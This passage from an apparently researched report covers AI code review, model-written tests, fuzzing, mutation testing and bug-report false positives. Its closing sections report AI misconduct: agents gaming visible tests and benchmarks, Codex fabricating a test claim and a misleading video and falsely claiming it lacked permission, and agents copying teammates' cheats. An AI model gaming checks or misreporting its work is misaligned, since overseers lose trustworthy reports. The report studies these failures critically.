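A more serious limit is that wrong answers don't lower the score. A model could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one and still get full credit, so the results give a miss rate but no false positive rate. Blind code review by Mythos 5 had a miss rate of 10 in 21 (48%) with three attempts, and the rate with a single attempt would have been at least as high.

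When the researchers repeated the blind code review with nine models, newer models missed fewer of the 21 bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Models are evidently getting better at working out the rule for themselves, although these programs may make that unusually easy, because the correct behavior of PNG images and SQL queries is publicly documented and a company's payroll rules usually aren't.

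### Was the missing rule really the obstacle?

With the same model and code, supplying the invariant raised the number of bugs found by code review from 11 to 20 and by informal proofs from 8 to 21. This suggests that the model could follow the code well enough but lacked information about what the code was supposed to do.

The difference in code review is unlikely to be chance. Informed review missed only one bug, so at most one bug was found without the invariant but missed with it. Either nine bugs went from missed to found and none from found to missed, or ten went from missed to found and one from found to missed. If the invariant made no difference and the bugs were independent, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.4% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. The bugs aren't fully independent, since 17 of them come from two projects, but the informal proofs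 improved even more with the invariant.

But the invariant may instead have helped by suggesting where to look. The researchers gave the model only the rule that the code broke, not a full list of the rules that SQLite must obey. Somebody who hears that "a transfer must survive a power failure" will go straight to the two writes and ignore the rest of the bank's software. Researchers could help separate these effects by telling the model which function is faulty but not which rule it breaks, or by including the broken rule in a list with fifty that the code obeys.

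*Will It Mythos?* (2026), an independent benchmark on the blog *I've done some things*, has the same problem. It collects nine security bugs that Claude Mythos had found. Several models can identify all nine when told where each bug is and what to look for. Because the hint gives both the place and the rule, the results can't show which matters more.

The blind trials may also understate what the model could do. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the runs turned up 316 bugs besides the 21 in the benchmark. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. A blind run that found one of these instead of the intended bug scored nothing. Some of the gap between blind and informed trials could therefore come from runs that found a different bug rather than no bug.

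Memorization is another possible explanation, because all 21 bugs were public and the models could have read about them in training. Stating the invariant might have reminded a model of a bug it had seen. Later models may also have trained on more of the fixes, which would exaggerate the improvement over time. The researchers checked for memorization by asking each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. This test can reveal memorization but can't rule it out, because a model that fails to recall a bug from a question may still recognize it in the code.

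Finding bugs that nobody had reported is better evidence against memorization. Faisal describes how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust, the part of the language meant to prevent access to invalid memory, always does so. Claude produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, because of a compiler fault that had gone unnoticed for more than seven years. With the same method, Claude found more than 100 bugs in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small programs written for eBPF are safe to run. Both cases had a public, precise rule, so the results also support the idea that models do well once they know the rule. People still had to check the results. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, asked Rust developers to confirm the five-line program before he reported it.

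In an announcement reproduced in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), Category Labs says that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when engineers asked for machine-checked proofs. This success may come from stating the rule, because somebody must write down exactly what to prove before a machine can check the proof. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that this work finds bugs because it forces people and models to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. The method of checking could instead matter more than the rule, perhaps because a proof makes the model read more carefully. In Anthropic's blind trials, however, asking for an informal proof found fewer bugs than ordinary review did.

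Fuzzing is the clearest exception. Even with the invariant, it found only one bug, probably because the generated inputs rarely created the conditions for the others. A checker has to make a program fail as well as recognize the failure, and sometimes making it fail is harder. Antithesis, a software testing company, describes a bug that had been in SQLite since 2010. The bug depended on two operations happening at almost exactly the same time, and SQLite's developers could not reproduce it in normal use. To confirm their fix, they had to add code to trigger it.

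The missing rule therefore seems to have been the main obstacle for a model reading these 21 programs, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing where to look. For a fuzzer, reaching the failure was at least as big an obstacle as the missing rule.

### When the old program is the oracle

A team that rewrites a program in another language has an unusually good oracle, because the new version should do what the old one did. The largest recent example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, a job he had expected to take a small team a year. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, Claude's developer, which bought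 Bun in December 2025.

He wanted to change languages because Bun kept having memory bugs, such as using memory after releasing it or forgetting to release it. The compiler for safe Rust rejects many of these mistakes. He asked for a mechanical translation that changed as little of Bun's behaviour as possible, so that the old code and its tests could show whether the new code was right. The tests contained about a million assertions. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version.

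Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers worked in separate conversations, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Other instances then fixed compiler errors and worked through the failing tests. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the code by hand.

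The reviewers caught mistakes that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory that the library still needed. The library would have used that memory after it was freed and then freed it a second time. A reviewer can recognize this bug without knowing anything about Bun's purpose, so it is much easier to catch than a violation of an unstated business rule.

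By July the new version was in wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices. At that scale, users would probably have noticed a fault that often crashed Claude Code. But Claude Code is only one of the programs that use Bun, and wide use doesn't show how many rarer defects the translation introduced.

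The old version was also an imperfect standard. Bun's developers had run the same tests with AddressSanitizer on every commit and fuzzed the program around the clock, and users still ran into crashes and memory leaks. Passing those tests shows that the new version matches the old one in the behavior the tests cover. Rust removes some of the old memory bugs, but a faithful translation keeps the old logic, including its mistakes. If Claude translated `transfer` into Rust in the same way, the two versions could give the same results on every test while both allowed the overdraft, the theft and the half-finished transfer.

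## How well models find faults in their own code

Claude wrote Bun's new code, and instances of Claude also reviewed it and caught real mistakes. This kind of review needs no test suite or second program, so a harness can add it to any project with a few model calls. How much it catches depends on how the harness sets up the review and on whether the model can recognize its own mistakes when it reads them.

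### Ways to arrange a review

In a typical review, the harness sends the model code and a request to list its faults, with a location and an explanation for each. The simplest arrangement adds this request to the conversation in which the model wrote the code. Asking a second time in that conversation seems to make the review worse. Song compared nine other arrangements with a single review in a fresh conversation. Only a second round in the original conversation scored significantly differently, at 21.7% against 28.6% for the single review. In Song's earlier work, an extra round had produced 62% more false positives without finding more of the planted errors. Perhaps the model lists its high-confidence findings in the first round, so only doubtful ones are left for the second.

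A reviewer in a fresh conversation can't see the writer's reasons, and the harness can open several such conversations and give each reviewer different instructions. For the transfer program, one reviewer might assume that every caller is a thief, another might assume that the power can fail after any line, and a third might compare each amount with the bank's rules. Without such instructions, a reviewer has to think of all these dangers itself. Luu, who calls these roles personas, found them a better use of time and money than asking the same question repeatedly, although repetition also helped. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticize correct code more often, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation.

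The harness can also have a second model review the code. Of Song's 150 planted errors, one fresh review by the writer's model found 56 and one by a strong model from another company found 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. The outside model has to be capable, because the cheapest that Song tried did no better than the writer's model reviewing its own work. A second model also adds false positives. By Song's rough count, about 9% of the outside models' false positives came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of those wrongly reported that some feature or tool didn't exist.

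Finally, the harness can reject any report unless the reviewer includes a small test that makes the fault appear, such as one that overdraws an account and prints the negative balance. Anyone can then rerun the test to check the report. This mostly removes false positives and does little for bugs that the reviewer never noticed.

### The arithmetic of repeated review

If a review has a 50% chance of finding any given bug, and reviews are independent, five reviews would together miss about 3% of bugs (0.5⁵).

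Suppose instead that the model never finds a fifth of the bugs, however many passes it makes, and has a 0.625 chance of finding each of the others on each pass. One pass still finds half of all bugs, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Five passes now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵, or about 21%.

| Passes | Missed if every bug is visible | Missed if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
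| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

A developer who measured only a single pass couldn't tell which column applied. In the right-hand column, further passes can't reduce the share of missed bugs below 20%, so finding the rest requires a check with different blind spots. If a second model also couldn't find 20% of the bugs, the share that neither model could find would be 4% if their blind spots were unrelated and 20% if they were identical.

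Song's two models found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors, and 85 between them. Independent reviewers with the same individual results would be expected to find about 96 together, so the two models tended to miss the same errors. Two fresh reviews by the writer's model overlapped more, sharing about 52% of the errors that either had found, compared with 37 to 46% when the second reviewer was a different model.

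These figures may understate the problem. According to Song's logs, the model that wrote the material also planted the errors, on request and in separate sessions. Accidental mistakes may be harder for the model to find, because it failed to notice them while writing, but it could evidently think of the errors it planted.

*Articulate but Wrong* tested whether models could find mistakes they had made by accident when rewriting programs. The model that changed a program's behaviour most often did so in 65% of its rewrites, but it missed essentially none of those changes. Another model changed the behaviour in 42% of its rewrites and missed every change. Skill at writing code was therefore a poor guide to skill at reviewing it, so a team would have to measure a model's reviewing skill directly.

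### Do independent authors make the same mistakes?

Long before language models, engineers hoped to get around blind spots with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

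In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately have unrelated failures. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the students worked without communicating. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in the geometry.

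In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs, and 27 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

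Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often not the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 is big enough. Programs by different agents and in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

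The experiment tested only code authors, but a reviewer with the same false belief about circles would probably approve the faulty code.

Voting helped even though the failures were related. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. When two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, they outvoted the correct one, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

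Looking for disagreements between programs is a better way to find bugs than taking a vote, because it exposes a fault unless every program shares it. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed on any of the million inputs, so comparing another agent's program with one of them would have revealed the circle mistake. A second model can be useful without being fully independent, but nobody knows in advance which mistakes it will share with the first.

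Better models may also share more mistakes. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Choosing among set answers differs from reviewing code, but the trend suggests that adding another leading model may become less useful as models improve.

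### Self-correction since 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, but noted that they did better with code when they were given the results of running it.

*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four older and fairly small open models could find and repair faults in C programs that the models had written for 100 beginners' tasks. The models were very poor at detecting errors and vulnerabilities in the programs, but much more useful once they were told what was wrong. They repaired 59% of the incorrect programs when given information about the failed tests, and 89% of the unsafe ones when given a report from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without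 running it.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that code could become less secure as a model tried to improve it over several rounds. Each round gives the model another chance to introduce a flaw, including vulnerabilities it may not detect.

Since those early results, coding agents have begun to run programs as they work, so they rarely have to correct themselves without outside feedback. Models have also become much better at finding faults. They found under 20% of the software vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The nine models that looked for 21 logic bugs improved in a similar way.

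A loop of review and revision may not be the best use of a model's time. Drafting, criticizing and rewriting code takes at least three model calls, so a fair comparison would give the alternative the same number. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that few had compared methods with equal budgets.

Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same budget of four, eight or sixteen calls. The baseline was to generate several separate solutions, rank them mainly with a static analyser, and keep the best. On measures the ranking didn't directly optimize, this baseline matched or beat self-refinement, a separate reviewer agent and several other methods in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons. Much of the benefit earlier studies credited to reviewing seems to have come from the extra calls.

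A wider comparison of 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar result. Compared with a single attempt, 51 techniques appeared to improve what they were meant to improve. Only one beat repeated sampling by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse than repeated sampling.

Kadam's results cover readability, speed and security as well as correctness, but they don't measure how many serious defects a reviewer finds in a large existing program. The baseline generates up to sixteen candidate solutions and chooses one, which isn't a workable way to fix a bug in something as large as a company's payment system. With both Gemma models tested, the chosen solution also failed more hidden tests as the number of candidates grew, perhaps because the analyser selected code that was tidy but wrong.

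Revisions can break working code. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, almost every technique made the two strongest models' solutions less correct than their first attempts. A loop that kept fixing problems the analyser flagged lowered correctness by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though it ran the public tests. On newer contest problems, which the models couldn't have seen in training, no technique made a clear difference to correctness. A loop should therefore be able to keep the original version when the revision is worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* recommends judging a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, rather than by how plausible its comments are.

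### Does a model go easy on its own code?

Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own work above equally good work by others. Song cites research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that found it in language models. Self-preference would be a particular problem for self-evaluation, because a model would be lenient with the mistakes that most need strict review.

A model that approves its own bad code may be showing self-preference, or it may approve bad code no matter who wrote it, as the lenient models did when Cuadron and Gupta showed them wrong implementations. To tell which, researchers need each model to judge its own programs and those of other models, using programs whose correctness is already known.

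Dolcetti and colleagues did this with their four models and found no evidence of self-preference. Some of the models strongly favoured one verdict whoever had written the code. Song's results also suggest that the model that wrote the code isn't at a special disadvantage when reviewing it. In a fresh conversation, it scored 40.7% on the code samples, compared with 37.2% for the strongest outside model. The outside models did better on the written tutorials. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and Dolcetti and colleagues used weak models, so neither study rules out self-preference in current coding agents.

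The remedy depends on which problem the model has. If it favours its own work, hiding who wrote the code or using another model should help. If it is lenient with all code, it needs a stricter standard, such as a test that the code must pass. The agents that praised their own mediocre work in the Anthropic engineer's account could have had either problem.

### The cost of false positives

Extra reviews find more faults but also produce more false positives. If each pass wrongly flags 5% of correct changes, and the harness accepts every report, five independent passes will flag about 23% of them.

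*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) tests a combination of four specialized checkers that rely on fixed rules rather than a language model. Together they caught 76% of 71 faulty samples but also flagged half of the 28 correct ones. The paper reports that using all four raised accuracy by 39.7 percentage points over the average single checker. That comparison makes the combination look better than it is, because on the 29 samples in that test the best checker alone was right 75.9% of the time and all four together 72.4%, a difference of one sample.

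The largest public count of a model's real and false reports comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce the findings and decide whether they are real. The May figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and cover Claude Mythos Preview alone. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard and cover all of the company's models.

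| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed by outside firms | Confirmed as real | Not reviewed by them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 (90.8%) | 21,119 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | 31,590 |

A rate of 94.2% is very good, but it may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most severe. It also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the models missed. Many of the published findings are memory errors, which are relatively easy to confirm because the program visibly misbehaves. Maaz and colleagues' agent had to guess the rules of ordinary Python packages, and a much smaller share of its reports were valid.

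A report of a real bug can still be useless. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many of the vulnerabilities it had reported duplicated one another.

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's reports to a project's maintainers without human review. By then, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate faults in its wider program and reviewed about 6,000 of them. It said the bottleneck was a shortage of people to check them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a trial in which security testers examined 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. Only one was invalid, but another 11 were genuine faults that duplicated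 known issues or other findings, so about one report in eight would have wasted a maintainer's time.

OSS Scanner moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, who may have less time for it. Anthropic acknowledges on its *OSS Scanner* page that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and it intends the service for projects that can keep up.

Maintainers' accounts vary. Dennis Snell, a developer, complained to Luu that he had spent a day going through worthless reports from Mythos that Anthropic had forwarded to his employer. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but Anthropic's were now as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. The accounts may differ because the reports improved,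 or because the two men received reports from different stages of Anthropic's process.

Luu thinks the process around the model matters at least as much as the model. When Snell complained, Luu was using a model he believes was moderately weaker than Mythos, and he was steadily finding bugs with no known false positives. He has independent agents repeatedly check each alleged reproduction of a bug. If users can see the bug, he also asks for a video, and has some agents examine the video and others the test code that produced it. Checking both separately is a sensible precaution, given the misleading video he got from Codex.

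A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose 50 of 100 bug reports are real, and a checking agent accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. If two agents must both accept a report and their mistakes are independent, about 40 real reports and 2 false ones survive. The harness also discards about 10 real bugs. If the agents share a misunderstanding, more than 2 false reports will survive.

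A harness that discards every report it can't reproduce will lose some of the real bugs that are hardest to find by other means. An overdraft is easy to reproduce, but a timing bug like the one in SQLite may not appear in any attempt. Keeping severe but unconfirmed reports in a separate list would be safer.

Reproducing a behavior also doesn't show that it is a bug. Ten agents could reproduce the overdraft, but the report would still be a false positive if the bank allows overdrafts.

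## Tests and fuzzers written by the agent itself

A review gives an opinion about one version of the code, but a test stays in the project and runs again after every later change, so both the benefits of a good test and the harm from a bad one continue.

Suppose an agent has written the two-line `transfer` and the user then asks it for more tests. To test a large transfer, the agent needs an expected result, and the easiest place to get one is the code. The function subtracts the amount, and 100 minus 150 is −50, so the agent writes this:

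```python
def test_large_transfer():
    write_balance("A", 100)
    write_balance("B", 0)
    transfer("A", "B", 150)
    assert read_balance("A") == -50
```

The test passes. If somebody later changes the function to forbid overdrafts, the test will fail, and the next agent to see the failure may put the bug back to make the test pass.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis call this a fault-enforcing test in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). They planted faults in 145 real changes to three large Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault and only 2.4 to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and correct code. Of the fault-enforcing tests, 83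 to 91% still enforced their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers followed.

The set-up encouraged such tests because the model had to revise each one until the test passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of attempts. But many test generators work this way, and so does an agent that stops when its tests pass.

Models write tests that catch more faults when they haven't seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and had five models write tests for them. The models wrote some tests in a conversation that already contained the faulty code and others in a new conversation with only the task description. The tests written from the description detected 25% of the faults, and those written after the code detected about 14%. Giving a model both the description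 and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step didn't close the gap. Both kinds of test ran nearly every line, so the difference was probably in their expected results. The study used small or older models and selected the hardest faults, so a leading agent would probably catch more than 25%.

Leading agents' own tests are still poor predictors of whether their code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, when an agent ended a stage with its own tests passing, its code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In a comparison of attempts at the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed in 52.9% of the attempts that ended with a passing self-test and 47.9% of those that ended with a failing one.

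### Testing a rule on many inputs

An ordinary test needs an expected result for each input. Property-based testing needs only a rule that every result must obey, and works like this:

1. The author states the rule, for example that no transfer may take a balance below zero.
2. The author writes a generator, which produces random valid inputs.
3. A library runs the program on each input and checks the rule.
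4. When an input breaks the rule, the library looks for a smaller one that also breaks it. This is called shrinking.

With Hypothesis, a Python library, a test of the overdraft rule looks like this:

```python
@given(st.integers(0, 1000), st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_no_overdraft(balance, amount):
    write_balance("A", balance)
    write_balance("B", 0)
    transfer("A", "B", amount)
    assert read_balance("A") >= 0
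```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. Half of all possible pairs overdraw the account, so the test would almost certainly fail on its first run, perhaps with a balance of 212 and an amount of 640. Hypothesis would then shrink this to something like a balance of 0 and an amount of 1, which makes the cause obvious.

The generator matters as much as the rule. If the author had chosen balances from 500 to 1,000 and amounts from 1 to 100, the test could run forever without failing. A rule can also be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses some of its input. The remaining items are still in order, so a test that checks only the order will pass.

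Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs. A typical fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, runs the program on the results and watches for a crash. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep the inputs that reach new parts and change those further. Over millions of runs, this gets them deeper into the program than purely random inputs would. The two methods overlap, and Luu says people at Centaur called all of this "tests".

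### Grading tests by planting faults

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) defines the mutation score as the percentage of mutants that the tests catch, excluding any that behave exactly like the original program.

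Here is a version of `transfer` that refuses overdrafts and amounts of zero or less:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > read_balance(source):
        return
    write_balance(source, read_balance(source) - amount)
    write_balance(target, read_balance(target) + amount)
```

The table shows seven planted faults and whether the original `test_transfer`, which moves 10 out of 100, catches them.

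| Planted fault | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First write adds instead of subtracting | A gains money | Caught |
| Second write subtracts instead of adding | B loses money | Caught |
| Second write deleted | The money disappears | Caught |
| Balance check uses `>=` instead of `>` | Nobody can move their whole balance | Missed |
| Balance check deleted | Overdrafts are possible | Missed |
| Check for `amount <= 0` deleted | A negative amount takes money from B | Missed |
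| `amount <= 0` becomes `amount < 0` | None, since moving 0 changes no balance | Not counted |

Six of the seven change the program's behaviour and the test catches three, so the score is 3/6, or 50%. A second test that tries to move 150 would raise it to 4/6 (67%), and a third that moves exactly 100 would raise it to 5/6 (83%).

Mutation testing is stricter than coverage, the share of the code the tests run. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example of tests that cover every line and branch but have a mutation score of only 4%. Models tend to test typical values and skip boundary values, such as a transfer of the entire balance.

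No tool can identify every mutant that leaves a program's behavior unchanged, so mutation scores are uncertain. In SciPy, one of the projects that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, the existing tests caught 12,032 of 20,544 mutants. A model then wrote tests that caught 3,483 of the remaining 8,512. The existing tests' score is between 59% and 78%, depending on how many of the other 5,029 mutants change SciPy's behavior.

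A high mutation score can also be misleading, because the tool can only alter code that exists. In the original two-line `transfer`, it could reverse either sign or delete either line, and `test_transfer` would catch all four faults. The score would be 100%, even though the function has three serious defects. No mutant would represent a missing ownership check, because the function has no such check to remove.

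Still, an agent can use planted faults to find gaps in its own tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) showed a model a set of tests and asked it for a fault that the tests would miss. The model succeeded on 88% of one set of short problems and 79% of another, and each success points to a test to add.

### How good the models' tests are

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, found that three popular agents' tests covered far more code than human-written tests, but much of the advantage came from writing more tests, and quality fell sharply in larger projects. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checked whether models' tests caught planted faults, and found that stronger models wrote fewer and more precise tests.

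*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often property-based tests miss bugs. It contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, all chosen because the libraries' own tests missed them and simple random inputs would almost never trigger them. An agent had to read the documentation, work out a rule and write a generator that reached the bug. When told to use Hypothesis and test everything in the documentation, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs.

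Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs, but only with those instructions. When the researchers just asked for a test that exposed a bug, it found one and stopped. The eight models in the main comparison missed different bugs, and together they reliably found all but two. This is more encouraging than the overlap between reviewers in Song's experiment, perhaps because models are less likely to misunderstand a written rule in the same way.

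Planted bugs may differ from real ones, so what such tests find in released software also matters. Naziri and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' agent on ten widely used programs, including PostgreSQL and two compilers, and reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of them, 65 of which were new, and had rejected three. The rest were awaiting an answer. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or hangs. The others were wrong results, which most fuzzers can't recognize.

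One of the wrong results came from cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent read the manual and wrote a 92-line model of its rules to use as the oracle. It then generated random schedules and compared cronie's answers with the model's. A schedule that should have run every second day starting on Sunday also ran at midnight on Monday.

These figures look good partly because a model had filtered the failures and the researchers had read every report before sending it. Of 30 unfiltered failures from a separate run, only nine were real bugs. In the compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent reached 73 to 85% as much code as the best specialized fuzzer. One of the specialized fuzzers found 23 compiler crashes and the agent found four different ones, so the two methods complement each other.

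Luu's experience fits this pattern. He says that on most projects, a fuzzer written by a model exposes real and often serious bugs within minutes. But he also found that, as of June 2026, these fuzzers missed basic things that even a hasty human author would have covered. For `transfer`, such a fuzzer might vary the amount but always start with the same balance, or make only one transfer at a time. Telling the model what to vary doesn't fully solve this, because it then combines the variations badly. The fuzzer would miss a bug that needs a nearly empty account, a retry and a restart unless somebody explained to the model how to combine them.

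He is harsher about ordinary tests. A compiler engineer told him that models aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Most of the people who praised the models' tests had done almost no testing before.

Luu has found that fuzzing usually finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false positives. But in Anthropic's experiment with 21 logic bugs, reading the code worked far better than fuzzing. Most projects have never had a fuzzer, but many of those bugs came from programs such as SQLite, which people have fuzzed for years. Reading probably did better because the bugs that fuzzers find easily had already been fixed.

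### Gaming a check

An agent can also pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure, which researchers usually call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make `test_transfer` pass could write a function that sets A to 90 and B to 10 whatever transfer is requested.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures test gaming by giving agents one set of tests and hiding another that uses the same features in combination. The gap between the two pass rates grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents had stored the answers to the visible tests in a table. Others had built features that worked separately but didn't share data, which could be an honest mistake. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is broken, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this result alone doesn't prove gaming.

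GenDB-V, a system from Cornell University, has agents write a database engine for a particular set of data and queries, along with a machine-checked proof that its answers are correct. The code never gave a wrong answer, and the first version of the GenDB-V paper reported that it ran 22 to 61 times as fast as two established databases, DuckDB and Umbra.

Thomas Neumann, one of Umbra's creators, read the generated code and described it in *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), on the blog Database Architects. The largest gains came from extra data structures that the agents had prepared for each query. In a plainer mode without them, the agents had relied on how the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows. Customer number *k* is always in row *k*. Orders use only eight numbers out of every 32, so a short formula gives the row of any order. For example, order 33 is in the ninth row,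 and the code can go to that row without searching.

The code then checks whether it has reached the right row and, if it hasn't, falls back on a very slow search. The benchmark's data never triggers this search, but Neumann warned that deleting a single row from a real database could.

The proof was still valid because it covered the answers, not the speed. Jiale Lao, one of GenDB-V's creators, agreed with Neumann's observations in a comment on the post and accepted that exploiting an accident of the data generator was unfair. The revised paper, *GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026), adds a step in which agents build databases that slow their own code down and then fix the weaknesses. On 29 databases that the agents had never seen, the code was very slow in 1,215 of 5,060 runs before this step and in none afterwards. It lost only about 8% of its speed on the original data.

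Lao and Trummer also examined Bespoke OLAP, a rival system that uses tests instead of proofs. With the same model, Bespoke OLAP produced code that gave wrong answers on valid data for 16 of 28 query types. Some of the code assumed, for example, that no order has more than 64 lines. The researchers had an interest in finding faults in a rival, and they built most of the failing databases to expose them, but the errors are real. Agents took shortcuts in both systems. A bad assumption could make the answer wrong in Bespoke OLAP, but in GenDB-V it made the program slow instead, because the proof had to hold for every valid database.

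Agents can also fabricate the evidence that a check relies on, as Codex did with the video it made for Luu. Codex had first blamed several changes that couldn't have caused the bug, then settled on a plausible one and said it had written a test confirming that cause. When Luu asked for a recording of the real application, Codex falsely claimed it lacked permission and offered the artificial browser environment instead. The fabrication would have failed if the harness had run the real application before and after the change.

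### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run teams of agents that read one another's work, which can spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to either submit correct code that failed or report the test as faulty.

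Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too. Some agents cheated without such an example. Of 68 single agents told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who weren't told this and saw an empty record.

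Agents can copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, a model reviewed the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that correct code couldn't. A harness should therefore remove rejected cheats from what other agents can read.

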